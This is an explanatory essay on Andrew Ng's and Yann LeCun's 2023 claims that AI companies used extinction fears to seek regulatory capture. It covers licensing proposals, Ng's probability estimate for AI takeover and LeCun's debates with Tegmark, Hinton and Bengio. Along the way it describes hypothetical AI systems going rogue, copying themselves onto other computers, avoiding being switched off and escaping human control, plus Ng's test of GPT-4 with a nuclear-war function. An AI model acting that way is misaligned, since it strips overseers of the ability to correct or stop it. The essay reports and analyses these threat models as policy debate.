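# Andrew Ng and Yann LeCun on AI extinction fears and regulatory capture

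## Regulatory capture and the proposals to license AI in 2023

In October 2023 Andrew Ng and Yann LeCun, two of the best-known researchers in machine learning, publicly accused large AI companies of using the fear of human extinction to win regulation that would protect them from competitors. Earlier that year company heads, academics and campaigners had warned that advanced AI might cause human extinction, and several of them had asked governments to license its development. Developers would then need government permission before building or releasing certain AI models. People on both sides of the dispute often used evidence about one of three separate questions to answer another: whether the danger is real, why people warn of it, and whom the proposed rules would favour.

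Ng co-founded Google Brain, a deep learning research group, and Coursera, an online teaching company, and later became chief scientist of the Chinese search company Baidu. In 2023 he was an adjunct professor at Stanford University and ran DeepLearning.AI, which offers courses, and AI Fund, which starts and finances AI companies. LeCun was chief AI scientist at Meta, the owner of Facebook, and a professor at New York University. He had shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science, with Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio for their work on neural networks. By 2023 the three disagreed publicly about whether that work was leading to dangerous AI.

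### What regulatory capture means

Wei, Ezell and colleagues, in *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, define regulatory capture as a policy outcome that goes against the public interest and results from industry influence on policymakers. Under this definition, a rule that companies lobbied for is not capture if it benefits the public, nor is a bad rule that a government wrote without industry influence.

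On this definition, a company that asks for regulation in its own interest has not yet captured the regulator. The United States had no licensing law for AI in October 2023, so Ng and LeCun could at most allege attempted capture. To judge that attempt, one has to work out what the rule would have done and whether it would have left the public worse off. The answer depends on how dangerous the models are, because a licence that shelters a few large companies hurts the public if the models are harmless but may benefit it if they could kill a great many people.

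The economist George Stigler gave the classic account of capture in 1971. He treated regulation as something an industry acquires for its own benefit, because the state can forbid others to compete and firms cannot lawfully do so themselves. One of his examples was the US Civil Aeronautics Board, which had not allowed a single new trunk airline since its creation in 1938. In this model, incumbents (companies already established in a market) want strict rules because they can afford to comply and newcomers can't. Wei and colleagues note that most people who speak of capture in AI policy have this version in mind.

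Later scholars widened the idea to cover the opposite case, in which industry uses its influence to get weak rules, weak enforcement or no rules at all. Most of the AI policy experts whom Wei and colleagues interviewed in early 2024 worried more about this case. Under Stigler's model, a chief executive who asks for licensing is suspect, whereas the later models give reason to suspect one who asks not to be regulated, or who praises regulation in general and then gets a particular bill weakened.

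Self-interested firms seldom campaign alone. In 1983, the American economist Bruce Yandle described the usual coalition as "bootleggers and Baptists". In the American South, Baptists campaigned for laws against selling alcohol on Sundays because they thought drinking on the Sabbath was wrong. Bootleggers, who sold alcohol illegally, gained from the same laws because legal shops had to close that day. The Baptists gave politicians a moral case to repeat in public, and the bootleggers supplied money or quiet support. The two groups did not need to coordinate.

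When the analogy is applied to AI, sincere campaigners about extinction are the Baptists and the large AI companies are the bootleggers. The analogy describes who supports a rule but can't show whether the rule is good, since drink does the same harm whether or not a bootlegger profits from Sunday closing. Likewise, a company might gain from public fear of its product and the product might still be dangerous. Motive matters when outsiders have to take someone's word, for instance about how a model behaves if only the company has tested it. A financial stake is then a reason to give the testimony less weight, but discounting it doesn't settle whether the danger is real. The arguments for and against the danger can mostly be examined without knowing who profits.

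The same caution applies to the accusers. Wei and colleagues question the sincerity of some corporate complaints about capture that seem self-serving, and their examples include LeCun and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. Meta was giving its models away in 2023 and had an obvious reason to dislike licensing, but that doesn't make LeCun wrong either.

### Open models and the burden of a licence

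Anyone can download, run and modify the weights of an open model. The weights are the learned numbers that determine what the model produces. In 2023 most people called such models "open source". OpenAI, Google and Anthropic kept the weights of their leading models on their own servers and let customers send requests to the models. Meta published the weights of its Llama 2 models in July 2023, and some much smaller developers published theirs too.

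Mistral 7B illustrates how a licence would affect such a developer. Mistral AI, a Paris start-up then a few months old, released this small language model in September 2023 on terms that let anyone use and alter it. Within weeks, another company, Hugging Face, had used it to build a chat model called Zephyr. *Written Statement of Dr. Max Tegmark to the AI Insight Forum* (Tegmark, 2023) proposed licensing terms to US senators that October. Mistral 7B was probably too weak to fall under them, but if it had, Mistral would have had to apply for a licence, prove that the model was fit for release, and undergo independent reviews of its safety procedures before training and of the finished model before deployment. If developers bore the cost, a start-up that gives its model away would have much less revenue to cover it than a company with millions of paying customers.

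Tegmark wanted monitoring to continue throughout a system's lifetime, and wanted developers of advanced general-purpose systems to be liable for the harm their systems cause. OpenAI can do this monitoring because it sees the requests that reach its servers, and it can cut off a user or withdraw a model. Mistral can't see what people do with their copies of its model, and it can't recall them. Hugging Face, for example, built Zephyr from Mistral's model. Either Mistral is liable for what Hugging Face and later developers make from the model, or each of those developers needs a licence too. Open developers have no means of meeting the monitoring requirement, so it may burden them more than the licence fee.

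Tegmark called the publication of model weights "an irreversible act" and wanted regulators to restrict it as a condition of the licence. People who think a future model could help someone make a pathogen will find that sensible, because no one can recall a model after its weights are published, but to those who think the danger is imaginary, the restriction looks like a ban on the incumbents' cheapest competitors.

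### The proposals of May to October 2023

Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, made the best-known request for AI licensing on 16 May 2023, in testimony to a US Senate subcommittee. According to the official transcript in the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I.* (2024), he suggested in his opening statement licensing and testing requirements for models "above a threshold of capabilities". When Senator Lindsey Graham asked whether tools like OpenAI's should need a licence, Altman said yes, and agreed that an agency should be able to take it away. Senator John Kennedy then asked each witness for specific reforms. Altman named three: an agency that licenses any effort above a certain scale of capabilities, safety tests that a model must pass before deployment (such as whether it can copy itself out of its developer's control), and audits by independent experts.

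Altman also proposed an exemption more than once. He told Senator Jon Ossoff that a new law should not stop the work of smaller companies, open-source developers and researchers. He thought the easiest way to draw the line was a compute threshold, which would apply the law to models trained with more than a set amount of computation, but he would have preferred a threshold based on dangerous abilities, such as manipulating people's beliefs or helping to create new biological agents. He told Senator Peter Welch that the regulatory pressure "should be on us" and on Google, and warned against regulatory burdens that OpenAI could handle but a smaller company couldn't. He told Senator Mazie Hirono that he wanted the licence for the much more powerful systems he expected later, and that current models did not need one.

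Altman's testimony doesn't fit Stigler's model neatly, because he asked for strict rules on his own company and lighter ones for its small rivals. But small developers would still "need to comply with things", as Altman put it, since a smaller model can also do great harm. The compute threshold might also have to come down as algorithms improved. An open developer would lose the exemption once its model caught up with OpenAI's, and would then need the same licence, with all the difficulties over modified copies. Altman also told Senator Cory Booker that only a relatively small number of companies would be able to build models at the leading edge. He said this had dangers but also benefits, since there would be fewer companies to watch. His remark can be read as a sensible point about oversight or as a view of the future market that suited OpenAI.

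Industry witnesses at the hearing disagreed about how to regulate AI. Christina Montgomery, IBM's chief privacy and trust officer, wanted Congress to regulate particular uses of AI rather than the technology itself. She told Graham that she did not think a new agency was necessary, and on licences she would say only "some of them, potentially, yes".

The third witness, Gary Marcus, was a cognitive scientist and emeritus professor at New York University who did not represent the companies. He supported an agency and wanted a safety review before wide deployment, like the one the US Food and Drug Administration conducts for medicines. He also warned that the whole plan was at risk of capture. He feared a rule that would achieve nothing for safety while its paperwork kept "the little players" out. This concern combines Stigler's model with the later ones, since the same law can be too weak to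 protect the public and still burdensome enough to protect incumbents. In June, in *Controlling AI*, Marcus (2023) called for a government approval process for any AI that a company deploys at large scale, and for independent scientists and civil society to help write the rules. He had sat three feet from Altman and thought him at least partly sincere about the risks, but said this didn't matter because what counted was the regulation that governments would actually produce.

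At the next hearing in the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I.* (2024) series, on 25 July 2023, Senator Richard Blumenthal listed a licensing regime for high-risk AI development among the standards on which he saw the two parties beginning to agree.

The Center for AI Safety published its *Statement on AI Risk* on 30 May 2023, between the two hearings. No other text tied the company heads so closely to the fear of extinction. The statement is a single sentence, which calls for "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI" to be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023) noted that the preamble was more than twice as long. Hinton and Bengio headed the list of signatories. Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic also signed, as did Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer,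 and Mustafa Suleyman, who then headed the start-up Inflection AI.

The sentence contains no request for licensing, reporting or any other rule, so anyone who describes it as lobbying for licensing needs other evidence. That evidence is easy to find for Altman, who had asked for licensing two weeks before. The theory fits another signatory, Emad Mostaque, badly. He ran Stability AI, a company known for publishing the weights of its image generator, and rules against open models would have hurt him.

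Academics made the more detailed proposals, in the same weeks that Ng and LeCun spoke out. On 24 October 2023, Bengio, Hinton and 22 other experts published a short policy paper. *Managing AI Risks in an Era of Rapid Progress* called on regulators to require model registration, incident reporting and the monitoring of large computing facilities straight away. It also recommended that regulators be able to test advanced systems before release, and that companies be liable for harms they could reasonably have foreseen and prevented. It reserved licensing for "exceptionally capable future AI systems", such as models that might escape human control, and said governments "must be prepared to license their development" and to pause it if necessary. TIME reported this the same day as a recommendation to require licences for such models, which is slightly stronger than the paper's wording.

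The group asked governments to spare small and predictable models and focus on those that need "billion-dollar supercomputers". Bengio told TIME that the objection about large companies was a "completely false argument", because only developers of the largest models would carry the burden under this proposal. He feared the other kind of capture, in which companies persuade legislators to pass a law that is too weak. Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist and co-author, said that sandwich shops face more regulation than AI companies, and that tens of thousands of new cafés and restaurants still open every year.

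Bengio's answer is better than the comparison with cafés, which shows that small firms survive rules that are cheap to satisfy. A licence for a frontier model would not be cheap. Bengio's answer works for a start-up like Mistral as it was in 2023, but less well for an open developer at the frontier, which Meta hoped to be. The measures the paper lists for exceptionally capable systems include security strong enough to keep out state-level hackers, and no company can protect its model weights from a foreign intelligence service while offering them for download.

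Tegmark, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and president of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, went further on the same day. In a written statement for the AI Insight Forum, a series of meetings that the Senate majority leader, Chuck Schumer, held with outside experts, he called for independent audits and licences before deployment, both for highly capable general-purpose systems and for narrower ones in high-risk uses such as critical infrastructure. He also called for a central federal authority and the registration of large purchases of computing hardware. He offered no exemption for small or open developers.

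Yet if Tegmark was a Baptist in Yandle's sense, his scheme would also have been very hard on the bootleggers, the incumbent AI companies. He held that regulators should refuse any licence to develop "uncontrollable" AI, meaning systems far better than humans at almost every mental task, until adequate safeguards existed. In the same statement, he said the leading companies aimed to build such systems, and he blamed "perverse profit incentives" for the race towards them.

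President Joe Biden signed *Executive Order 14110* (2023) on 30 October 2023. It required AI companies to report to the US government but not to get its permission. A company had to tell the government when it trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, or more than 10²³ if the model was trained mainly on biological sequence data. The company also had to describe how it protected the model's weights and hand over the results of its safety tests.

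No open model of the time came near the general threshold. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations for each parameter (each of the model's learned numbers) and each token, or fragment of text, in the training data. The largest Llama 2 model had 70 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on 2 trillion tokens:

6 × (7 × 10¹⁰) × (2 × 10¹²) ≈ 8.4 × 10²³ operations

That is less than one per cent of 10²⁶. The order's only instruction on open weights was for the Commerce Department to consult the public and report on their risks and benefits. The order stayed in force for less than fifteen months. The White House (2025) notified Congress that President Donald Trump had revoked it on 20 January 2025.

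## Andrew Ng's argument, October to December 2023

On 30 October 2023 the *Australian Financial Review*, a business newspaper, published the interview that made Ng's accusation widely known. Ng told the paper that some large technology companies did not want open-source rivals and were therefore "creating fear of AI leading to human extinction". Lobbyists, he said, had used that fear as "a weapon" to argue for laws that would badly damage open-source developers. According to 80 Level's *Google Brain Founder*, he also said he would hate to see "a standard regulatory capture playbook" from other industries succeed in AI. SiliconANGLE's *Google Brain founder Andrew Ng says threat of AI causing human extinction* (2023) reports his view that the fear of extinction and the call for burdensome licences were both bad ideas, and that together they produced the "massively, colossally dumb idea" of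 licensing AI.

Many readers thought Ng had called the companies liars. The aggregator Best of AI (2023) reproduced the newspaper's headline, *Google Brain founder says big tech is lying about AI extinction danger*. Business Insider's *Google Brain cofounder says Big Tech companies are inflating fears* (2023) had a milder headline but used "lying" in its summary, and VentureBeat's *AI pioneers Hinton, Ng, LeCun, Bengio amp up x-risk debate* attributed the word to Ng in quotation marks. None of the full sentences these outlets quote from Ng contains the word.

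To lie, a person has to say something they believe is false. A chief executive may believe that AI could kill everyone and still talk about it more often, or more loudly, because the talk helps the company. The charge of "creating fear" covers both that case and lying, so it is easier to defend than a charge of lying, though it is still serious.

Ng thought that "thoughtful regulation would be much better than no regulation", but that many countries were heading for AI rules that would be worse than none.

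### Who gains from fear

In his Halloween letter that week, *Exaggerated Fear of AI Is Causing Real Harm*, Ng wrote, "I don't doubt that many people who share such worries are sincere." The headlines left out this concession, which appeared in The Batch, DeepLearning.AI's newsletter. He repeated it in *Written Statement of Andrew Ng Before the U.S. Senate AI Insight Forum*, submitted for the forum's 6 December session on "doomsday scenarios". In both texts he listed people who had reasons to spread fear anyway, and he lengthened the list in *The Psychology of AI Doom*, published in The Batch at Halloween 2024.

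| Who | What they gain from fear, according to Ng |
| --- | --- |
| Large AI companies | Licences and heavy reporting duties that keep out new and open competitors; investors who think a world-ending technology must be worth a lot; a chance to sell their own product as the safe one |
| Non-profits | Donations to fight "phantoms" of their own making |
| Individuals | Attention, which can lead to speaking fees |
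| Legislators | Campaign contributions for acting tough on technology companies, and credit as saviours |
| Compliance businesses | Customers who need help with the new rules |

The list identifies who might profit but doesn't show that anyone acted for profit. Ng named no company in the interview. His most direct evidence about corporate motives concerns a message unrelated to extinction. In a talk at Stanford on 25 October, transcribed in Stanford eCorner's *The Near Future of AI* (2023), he said that at least one big technology company had an explicit public relations strategy of telling people that only big companies had the data and computing power for AI, so others should give up. He knew this from the company's internal discussions. This evidence makes it more believable that such a company would try to scare off competitors.

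Hinton replied on X by 31 October. Business Insider's *AI's most famous leaders are in a huge fight* (2023) reports that he described Ng's claim as one about "a big-tech conspiracy" and cited his own resignation as evidence against it: "I left Google so that I could speak freely about the existential threat." LeCun sided with Ng.

Hinton's example is good evidence that the fear does not come only from companies protecting their market. He was among the best-known people giving the warning, and he gave up a post at one of those companies. DW's *AI 'godfather' quits Google and voices fears about the field* (2023) quotes his explanation from May that he wanted to discuss the dangers "without considering how this impacts Google". He would have had less reason to leave if Google had been eager for its scientists to frighten the public. But he also said then that Google had "acted very responsibly",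 so he was not accusing it of silencing him.

Hinton's reply is weaker against what Ng actually said. Ng had allowed that many of the people who were worried were sincere. Hinton showed that he was one of them, a Baptist in Yandle's terms, but a lobbyist at another firm could still be a bootlegger who repeats Hinton's warnings for commercial reasons.

The public statements of large companies are a better test of Ng's argument. If fear of extinction helped these companies, we would expect their chief executives to spread it. At the end of 2024 The Obsolete Newsletter, by a freelance journalist, compared what the heads of the biggest technology firms had said, and found that Elon Musk was the only current one to state outright that AI was an existential risk. Satya Nadella of Microsoft had said in 2023 that he was "not at all worried" about the arrival of human-level AI. Mark Zuckerberg of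 Meta had called fear of an AI takeover "more hysterical" than valid, and Jensen Huang of Nvidia said he had never worried about the technology. The companies whose leaders did warn of extinction were mainly OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Ng's phrase "large tech companies" therefore covers many firms whose leaders did the opposite of what he described. The comparison does not rule out a narrower claim, raised as an objection by a reader of the newsletter, that a few people could still have exploited the fear. The reader thought Altman's conduct was consistent with having done so.

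Stuart Russell, by contrast, accused the same industry of holding regulation back. Fortune (2023) reported that he told a London audience in September 2023 that technology companies had lulled governments into inaction with decades of talk about regulation stifling innovation. Ng's own account of Washington also suggests that extinction fears would be a poor lobbying tool there. In mid-November, in The Batch's *Keep Open Source Free!* (2023), he wrote that few senior US officials he spoke to thought extinction a realistic risk, and that the topic tended to produce "eye-rolls". They worried about disinformation. A separate group wanted to slow the spread of open models to keep them from America's adversaries, a motive that depends neither on fear of extinction nor on a company's wish for protection. Ng thought European officials took extinction more seriously.

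By Halloween 2024, Ng was more cautious about motives. After setting out his longer list, he wrote in The Batch that any particular person's motives are hard to guess, so he usually argued about what a policy would do. That is sound advice, but it is hard to reconcile with his interview the year before.

It also protects him, because if a financial incentive were enough to discredit a warning about AI, it would discredit Ng's reassurance too. He has a large commercial interest in AI. AI Fund's *Media Kit* lists more than $370 million in backing for his venture studio and names him as executive chairman of another AI company, LandingAI. His main evidence that fear was already doing harm came from high school students who told Kira Learning, an AI Fund company, that they were wary of a field that might end humanity. Such students are also future customers for AI courses. Ng joined Amazon's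 board in April 2024, according to Fortune's *Amazon adds AI heavyweight Andrew Ng to board of directors* (2024). Axios' *Coursera investing $100 million in Andrew Ng's new startup* (2026) reported that Coursera, which he chairs, put that sum into his new education company, LearnVector, in July 2026. Licences on large models could raise costs for the start-ups he finances, and public fear could shrink their markets.

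### Regulating applications instead of models

Ng's case against licensing does not depend on why anyone supports it. In the Senate statement he distinguished AI technology from its applications. A trained model in a company's data centre that no end user can reach is technology, "essentially a piece of math". It becomes an application when engineers build it into something with a purpose, such as software for medical diagnosis. Regulators can set requirements for applications, for example that medical devices and self-driving cars be safe and that lending software not discriminate. Ng thought they could not sensibly do this for a model that might end up in any of these products.

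Ng compared AI to the electric motor. A 100-horsepower motor that drives a car can do more damage than a 2-horsepower motor that runs a blender, but either could go into a dangerous medical device, run machinery in a bioweapons lab or power an armed drone. Governments therefore regulate medical devices and weapons rather than motors. Ng thought that a compute threshold, like the one in Biden's executive order, made the same mistake as regulating motors by horsepower. In his November letter, he applied this distinction between a technology and its uses to the European Union's AI Act, then still a draft. He praised its rules for software that sorts job applications or predicts crime, but objected to reporting duties for companies that develop foundation models, the general-purpose models on which others build.

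The analogy works for many everyday harms. A small model can give bad medical advice or write propaganda, and a compute threshold would miss it. The analogy works less well for abilities that nobody planned. An engineer knows what a larger motor will do before building it, whereas AI developers often find out what a larger model can do only after training it. At the same forum, in *Written Statement of Professor Yoshua Bengio* (2023), Bengio argued that regulators should therefore rely on whatever signs of danger are available before a system is built, including the amount of training computation. Used this way, a threshold only identifies models that deserve a closer look.

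Ng had given some support to this view at Stanford. He told the audience that scaling laws, which relate a model's performance to its size and training, let researchers predict the behaviour of very large models quite well from moderate ones. If so, computation gives some indication of ability. But scaling laws predict average performance better than any particular dangerous skill, so a threshold will still cover harmless models and miss some harmful ones.

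Ng wanted AI rules to tighten as an application gained users, instead of applying above a compute threshold. US workplace safety rules are similarly stricter for large employers than for small ones. A chatbot with 100 million users can spread far more disinformation than a research project with 100, and its owner can better afford lawyers. Ng also wanted Congress to require large platforms to let government agencies, academics and journalists scrutinise them. His example was YouTube, which for years tuned its recommendations to keep people watching. Most of its employees did not realise that this amplified hateful content. A pending bill would have required such openness from social media companies, and Ng wanted it to cover any company that delivers content to a large audience. He also called for funding for federal agencies to study AI risks and estimate their probability.

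These rules would fall mainly on companies such as OpenAI and Google and would spare a start-up that gives its model away, which fits Ng's complaint about incumbents. Their weakness is that a model's reach is a poor measure of some dangers. Disinformation needs an audience, but a terrorist who wants help with a pathogen is a single user, perhaps running an open model on a private computer. Reach also fails to measure the danger of a model that a company keeps for its own use.

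Ng and Russell drew different lessons from aviation. Ng told the Stanford audience that early aircraft killed many people, that engineers and regulators learned from the crashes, and that passengers now fly without fear. Russell, in *Written Statement of Stuart Russell* (2023), pointed out that aircraft makers must show regulators that their designs are safe before anyone flies in them, and asked the same of AI developers. Bengio compared AI with new drugs instead. Learning from accidents works when survivors can apply the lessons, so whether Ng's comparison applies to AI depends on how bad the first serious accident could be.

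The proposals at the forum also show that Ng had reason to worry for open models. Russell wanted regulators to be able to shut down any system that crossed certain red lines, for example by copying itself onto other computers. For open models, every copy would have to register itself and carry code that let the regulator terminate it. Nobody can guarantee that when any user can alter the weights, so the rule would come close to banning open models. Bengio wanted a regulator, not a company's chief executive, to decide whether a powerful frontier model could be open. He noted that people had removed the safety protections from Meta's Llama 2 for a few hundred dollars.

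These proposals are much harder to see as favouring the incumbents. Bengio feared the concentration of power in one closed system, and suggested several government-funded non-profit laboratories in different democracies. Malo Bourgon, head of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that studies the control of smarter-than-human AI, went furthest. In *Written statement of MIRI CEO Malo Bourgon to the AI Insight Forum* (2023), he called for a government office that could license frontier development, a register of advanced chips, and a coalition of countries that would ban smarter-than-human AI until scientists broadly agreed that it was safe. An incumbent might welcome the licence, but the ban would stop it from building the product its investors had funded.

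### One in ten million

The disagreement over rules depends largely on how big the danger is, and Ng was one of the few participants to publish numbers. He had sought out Hinton and other worried researchers and found their arguments "frustratingly vague". Some feared that a malicious person would use AI to make a bioweapon. Others feared that AI might wipe out humans inadvertently, as humans have wiped out other species. Ng thought these arguments amounted to "it could happen", which he could no more disprove than he could prove that radio signals from Earth won't attract murderous aliens.

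In the Senate statement he proposed to list the steps that a catastrophe requires, estimate the probability of each, and multiply. His example was an AI takeover that ends in extinction within 100 years:

- One of the world's top AI systems goes rogue and adopts a goal that involves wiping out humanity: less than 0.1%.
- The other leading AI systems fail to notice it and raise the alarm or stop it: less than 1%.
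- The rogue system gains the ability to kill every human: less than 1%.

0.001 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0000001, or 1 in 10 million per century

At that rate, the expected wait for extinction from this cause would be about a billion years. Ng called the calculation hypothetical and some of its assumptions debatable, but he believed the risk was "vanishingly small".

The multiplication is valid only if each probability after the first is conditional, meaning that it assumes the earlier steps have already happened:

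P(extinction) = P(rogue) × P(not stopped, if rogue) × P(able to kill everyone, if rogue and not stopped)

Ng's wording follows this form, but his reasons for the low numbers mostly describe normal conditions. He expected other systems to stop a rogue one because companies and universities were getting better at identifying AI risks. Yet if a leading system has gone rogue, their methods have already failed once, and other leading systems trained in similar ways may have the same flaw. He thought the safeguards around nuclear weapons would make it very hard for an AI to gain the means of extinction. But by that point in the calculation, the system is among the most capable in the world and nobody has stopped it, possibly for decades.

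Suppose that Ng is right that a leading system has only a 0.1% chance of going rogue, but that it then has a 50% chance of escaping the others and, if it does, a 20% chance of gaining the means to kill everyone. The result is 1 in 10,000, a thousand times his figure. With a 10% chance of going rogue, the sum becomes:

0.10 × 0.50 × 0.20 = 0.01, or 1%

Nobody has measured these inputs, and they are no better than Ng's, but they show that the method can produce almost any answer. With a world population of about 8 billion, Ng's estimate implies 800 expected deaths per century, and 1% implies 80 million. Pekingnology, a newsletter about China, cites Hinton's estimate of a 10 to 20% chance that AI wipes out humanity, which is at least a million times Ng's. Even someone who thinks Ng is probably right can't simply adopt his number. If they give his inputs a 99% chance of being correct and the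 1% result a 1% chance, their overall estimate is about 1 in 10,000, nearly all of it from the small chance that Ng is wrong.

Ng's 0.1% for a rogue system has to cover every leading system built over a century. If companies build ten a year, each of the 1,000 systems can have only about a one-in-a-million chance of going wrong. His evidence was how the models of 2023 behaved. In *AI Doomsday Scenarios and How to Guard Against Them*, a letter published in The Batch the week after the forum, he described giving GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, a function that would supposedly start a global nuclear war. He told the model to reduce carbon emissions and added that humans were their biggest cause. He tried many variations of the prompt, but GPT-4 never called the function and instead chose options such as a publicity campaign about climate change.

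The result is reassuring about GPT-4 but provides little evidence about a failure rate as low as 0.1%. By a standard statistical rule, it takes about 3,000 independent trials without a failure to be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 0.1%. The test also could not distinguish Ng's position from that of his opponents, since Bourgon had written that present-day systems posed no existential threat. He thought extinction was the most likely outcome if developers built systems smarter than humans before learning how to control them.

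Ng's calculation also covers only one route to disaster. Bengio described others at the forum. A person might deliberately instruct a powerful AI to preserve itself above all else. Organisations might hand over more and more decisions to AI to keep up with competitors, until humans had lost control without any single system going rogue. The total risk is the sum of the risks from each route, minus any overlap, so it could be large even if the risk from one route is tiny. Ng's last step also leaves out permanent loss of control, which would count as an existential catastrophe even if everyone survived.

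Ng took deliberate misuse more seriously, and in the December letter he called it the main doomsday risk that deserved more study. He doubted that AI would help much with a bioweapon, because an attacker has to plan, run experiments, and manufacture and release the weapon. He cited Amdahl's law, a rule from computing about the limits of speeding up one part of a task. If AI eliminated a step that takes 10% of the effort, 90% would remain, and the project would go only about 1.1 times as fast. This is a good argument about time but a weaker one about ability, since an attacker who is stuck for lack of one piece of expertise gains much more than 10% from a tool that supplies it. Ng partly conceded this when he wrote that AI might be dangerous if it exposed specialised procedures that were not publicly known, and he suggested keeping such data out of training.

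Even a perfect estimate of the risk would not settle the question of motive. If the chance is 1 in 10 million, Hinton and Bengio are badly wrong, but they may be wrong in good faith. Ng himself offered an explanation for such fears that involves no financial incentive. He cited the psychologist Daniel Kahneman on people's tendency to overestimate vivid disasters, and thought that some AI scientists had overestimated AI catastrophes in this way. If the chance is 1% or more, a company may still exaggerate it to burden its competitors.

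## Yann LeCun's exchanges with Tegmark, Hinton and Bengio in autumn 2023

Ng accused large technology companies of spreading fear without naming any of them, but LeCun named three chief executives. LeCun also told the academics warning of extinction that they were unintentionally helping those executives. He argued this publicly for about six weeks, mostly in short social media posts.

### The Facebook debate and the Financial Times interview

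In mid-October LeCun wrote on Facebook that a "silent majority" of AI scientists and engineers, who thought AI was powerful and reliable, should speak up. The post drew more than 150 comments, according to VentureBeat's *AI pioneers Yann LeCun and Yoshua Bengio clash*. Bengio replied that researchers still did not know how to design AI systems that were both powerful and safe, and he compared releasing such systems openly to handing out dangerous weapons. LeCun rejected the comparison, arguing that people design AI to enhance human intelligence, not to cause harm, and that plenty of money was already going into making it safe. Jason Eisner, a Johns Hopkins professor who also worked at Microsoft, sided with Bengio on the weapons comparison. Bengio acknowledged that no policy could eliminate the risk, but thought that restricting access to powerful systems would limit the harm.

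LeCun's answer is about what a model's designers intend, whereas Bengio was worried about what anyone who later gets hold of it might do. Manufacturers make fertiliser to feed crops, for example, but people have also used it to make bombs.

LeCun also spoke to the Financial Times that month, ahead of the British government's AI safety summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November. He said of the leading companies, "They want regulatory capture under the guise of AI safety." He thought they had a "superiority complex" because they argued that the world could trust only them to develop AI safely. He believed rules on research and development would entrench them. He said people had called for similar controls on the early internet, which had flourished because it stayed open and decentralised.

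LeCun also told the newspaper why he thought the danger was small. He said science fiction had taught people to expect that machines smarter than humans would want to rule them, but "intelligence has nothing to do with a desire to dominate". If it did, he argued, Einstein would have been rich and powerful. He said the models of 2023 could not plan or really reason, and no car could teach itself to drive in about 20 hours of practice, as a 17-year-old can. He compared regulating the leading models to regulating jet airliners in 1925. LeCun did expect machines to surpass humans in most fields one day, and thought developers could control them by encoding "moral character", much as laws govern people.

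LeCun's remark about planning and reasoning looks weaker now than it did in 2023. His argument from Einstein holds up better, but it answers only those who think a machine would want power for its own sake. Bengio worried instead that a system pursuing almost any goal would have a reason to avoid being switched off, since it couldn't reach the goal once it was off. As for moral character, one of the companies LeCun was criticising was already trying something similar. The Decoder's *Meta's AI chief says OpenAI's and Google Deepmind's AI optimism is overblown* pointed out that Anthropic had written a constitution for its chatbot, Claude. Bengio thought nobody could yet say whether such a text would constrain a system much cleverer than the people who wrote it.

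### The charge against Altman, Hassabis and Amodei

On 29 October Tegmark thanked the British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, and the president of the European Commission, Ursula von der Leyen, for taking existential risk seriously. He wrote that the arguments for this risk "can't be refuted with snark and corporate lobbying alone", which was presumably aimed at Meta. He credited the arguments to a list of people that began with Alan Turing and ended with Altman, Hassabis and Amodei, and he asked LeCun for "arguments rather than acronyms". LeCun replied the same day, in a post that DailyAI reproduces, that Altman, Hassabis and Amodei were "the ones doing massive corporate lobbying" and were attempting regulatory capture. He said that Tegmark, Hinton and Bengio were "giving ammunition" to people who wanted to ban open AI research.

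Taken together, his posts that week contain an argument in five steps:

1. Hinton, Bengio, Tegmark and others warn that AI could wipe out humanity.
2. Lobbyists for companies with closed models use the warnings to argue for limits on open research, code and models.
3. Governments impose the limits, and open AI disappears.
4. A few companies on the US West Coast and in China then control the AI platforms.
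5. People will get most of their information through AI assistants, so those companies control what LeCun called people's "entire digital diet". Democracy and cultural diversity suffer.

LeCun thought that if the warnings succeeded, a few companies would "inevitably" control AI, and that Tegmark too would call this a catastrophe. He wanted AI platforms that anyone could contribute to, like Wikipedia. The Decoder's *Meta-AI chief Yann LeCun fears bleak AI future* quotes him on the prospect of corporate control: "This is what keeps me up at night." Bengio had just used nearly the same words in a Canadian newspaper about the risks of AI itself.

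LeCun's argument is weakest where it claims that lobbyists were using Tegmark's warnings to restrict open-source AI. Altman had told the Senate in May that a new law should not stop the work of open-source developers. But Tegmark himself had asked senators to restrict the publication of model weights only five days before LeCun's post, so it is odd to describe him as someone whose warnings lobbyists had borrowed. It is also too strong to say that regulation would "inevitably" leave a few companies in control of AI. Governments can exempt all but the largest models, as Bengio and Hinton had proposed that same week, and a few companies may come to control AI even if governments do nothing, because training the best models costs so much.

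The last step of LeCun's argument is more persuasive and doesn't depend on anyone's view of extinction. If most people ask the same two or three assistants their questions, the companies that train those assistants greatly influence what people believe. But Meta was itself a West Coast company, and its feeds already selected much of what its users read.

LeCun also objected that calling for regulation of AI research implied that the engineers were incompetent, reckless, self-destructive or evil. Tangermann's *Godfather of AI Warns That Powerful Companies Are Seizing Control of It* quotes him as writing that AI was not "some natural phenomenon beyond our control". Particular people were building it, he wrote, and he and Tegmark knew them. He left out the most common reason for regulating an industry, which is that decent people work for firms whose profits sometimes conflict with their customers'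 safety. Bengio later gave the example of thalidomide, a drug with horrible side effects. He added that AI engineers directly design only how a model learns, not how it behaves, so good intentions offer less protection than they would in building a bridge.

Hassabis answered LeCun on 31 October, telling CNBC, "I pretty much disagree with most of those comments from Yann." NBC Chicago carried the interview as *Google DeepMind boss hits back at Meta AI chief over 'fearmongering' claim*. Hassabis denied that Google DeepMind was seeking regulatory capture. He was concerned about present harms such as deepfakes and bias, about bad actors repurposing AI, and, in the longer term, about whether humans could control systems as capable as themselves. He wanted to discuss regulation early, not "on the eve of some of these dangerous things happening".

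The denial proves little, since a company that wanted regulatory capture would also deny it. DeepMind was closely advising the British government on AI before the summit, so it had the access to government that capture requires, but that doesn't show what it asked for. Hassabis also described misuse as a question of "proliferation" and of access to the systems. LeCun had most reason to be suspicious of this view, because the surest way to limit access to a model is to keep its weights private, as Google did. But Bengio, who had no closed model to sell, held the same view of access.

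### LeCun's difference with Ng

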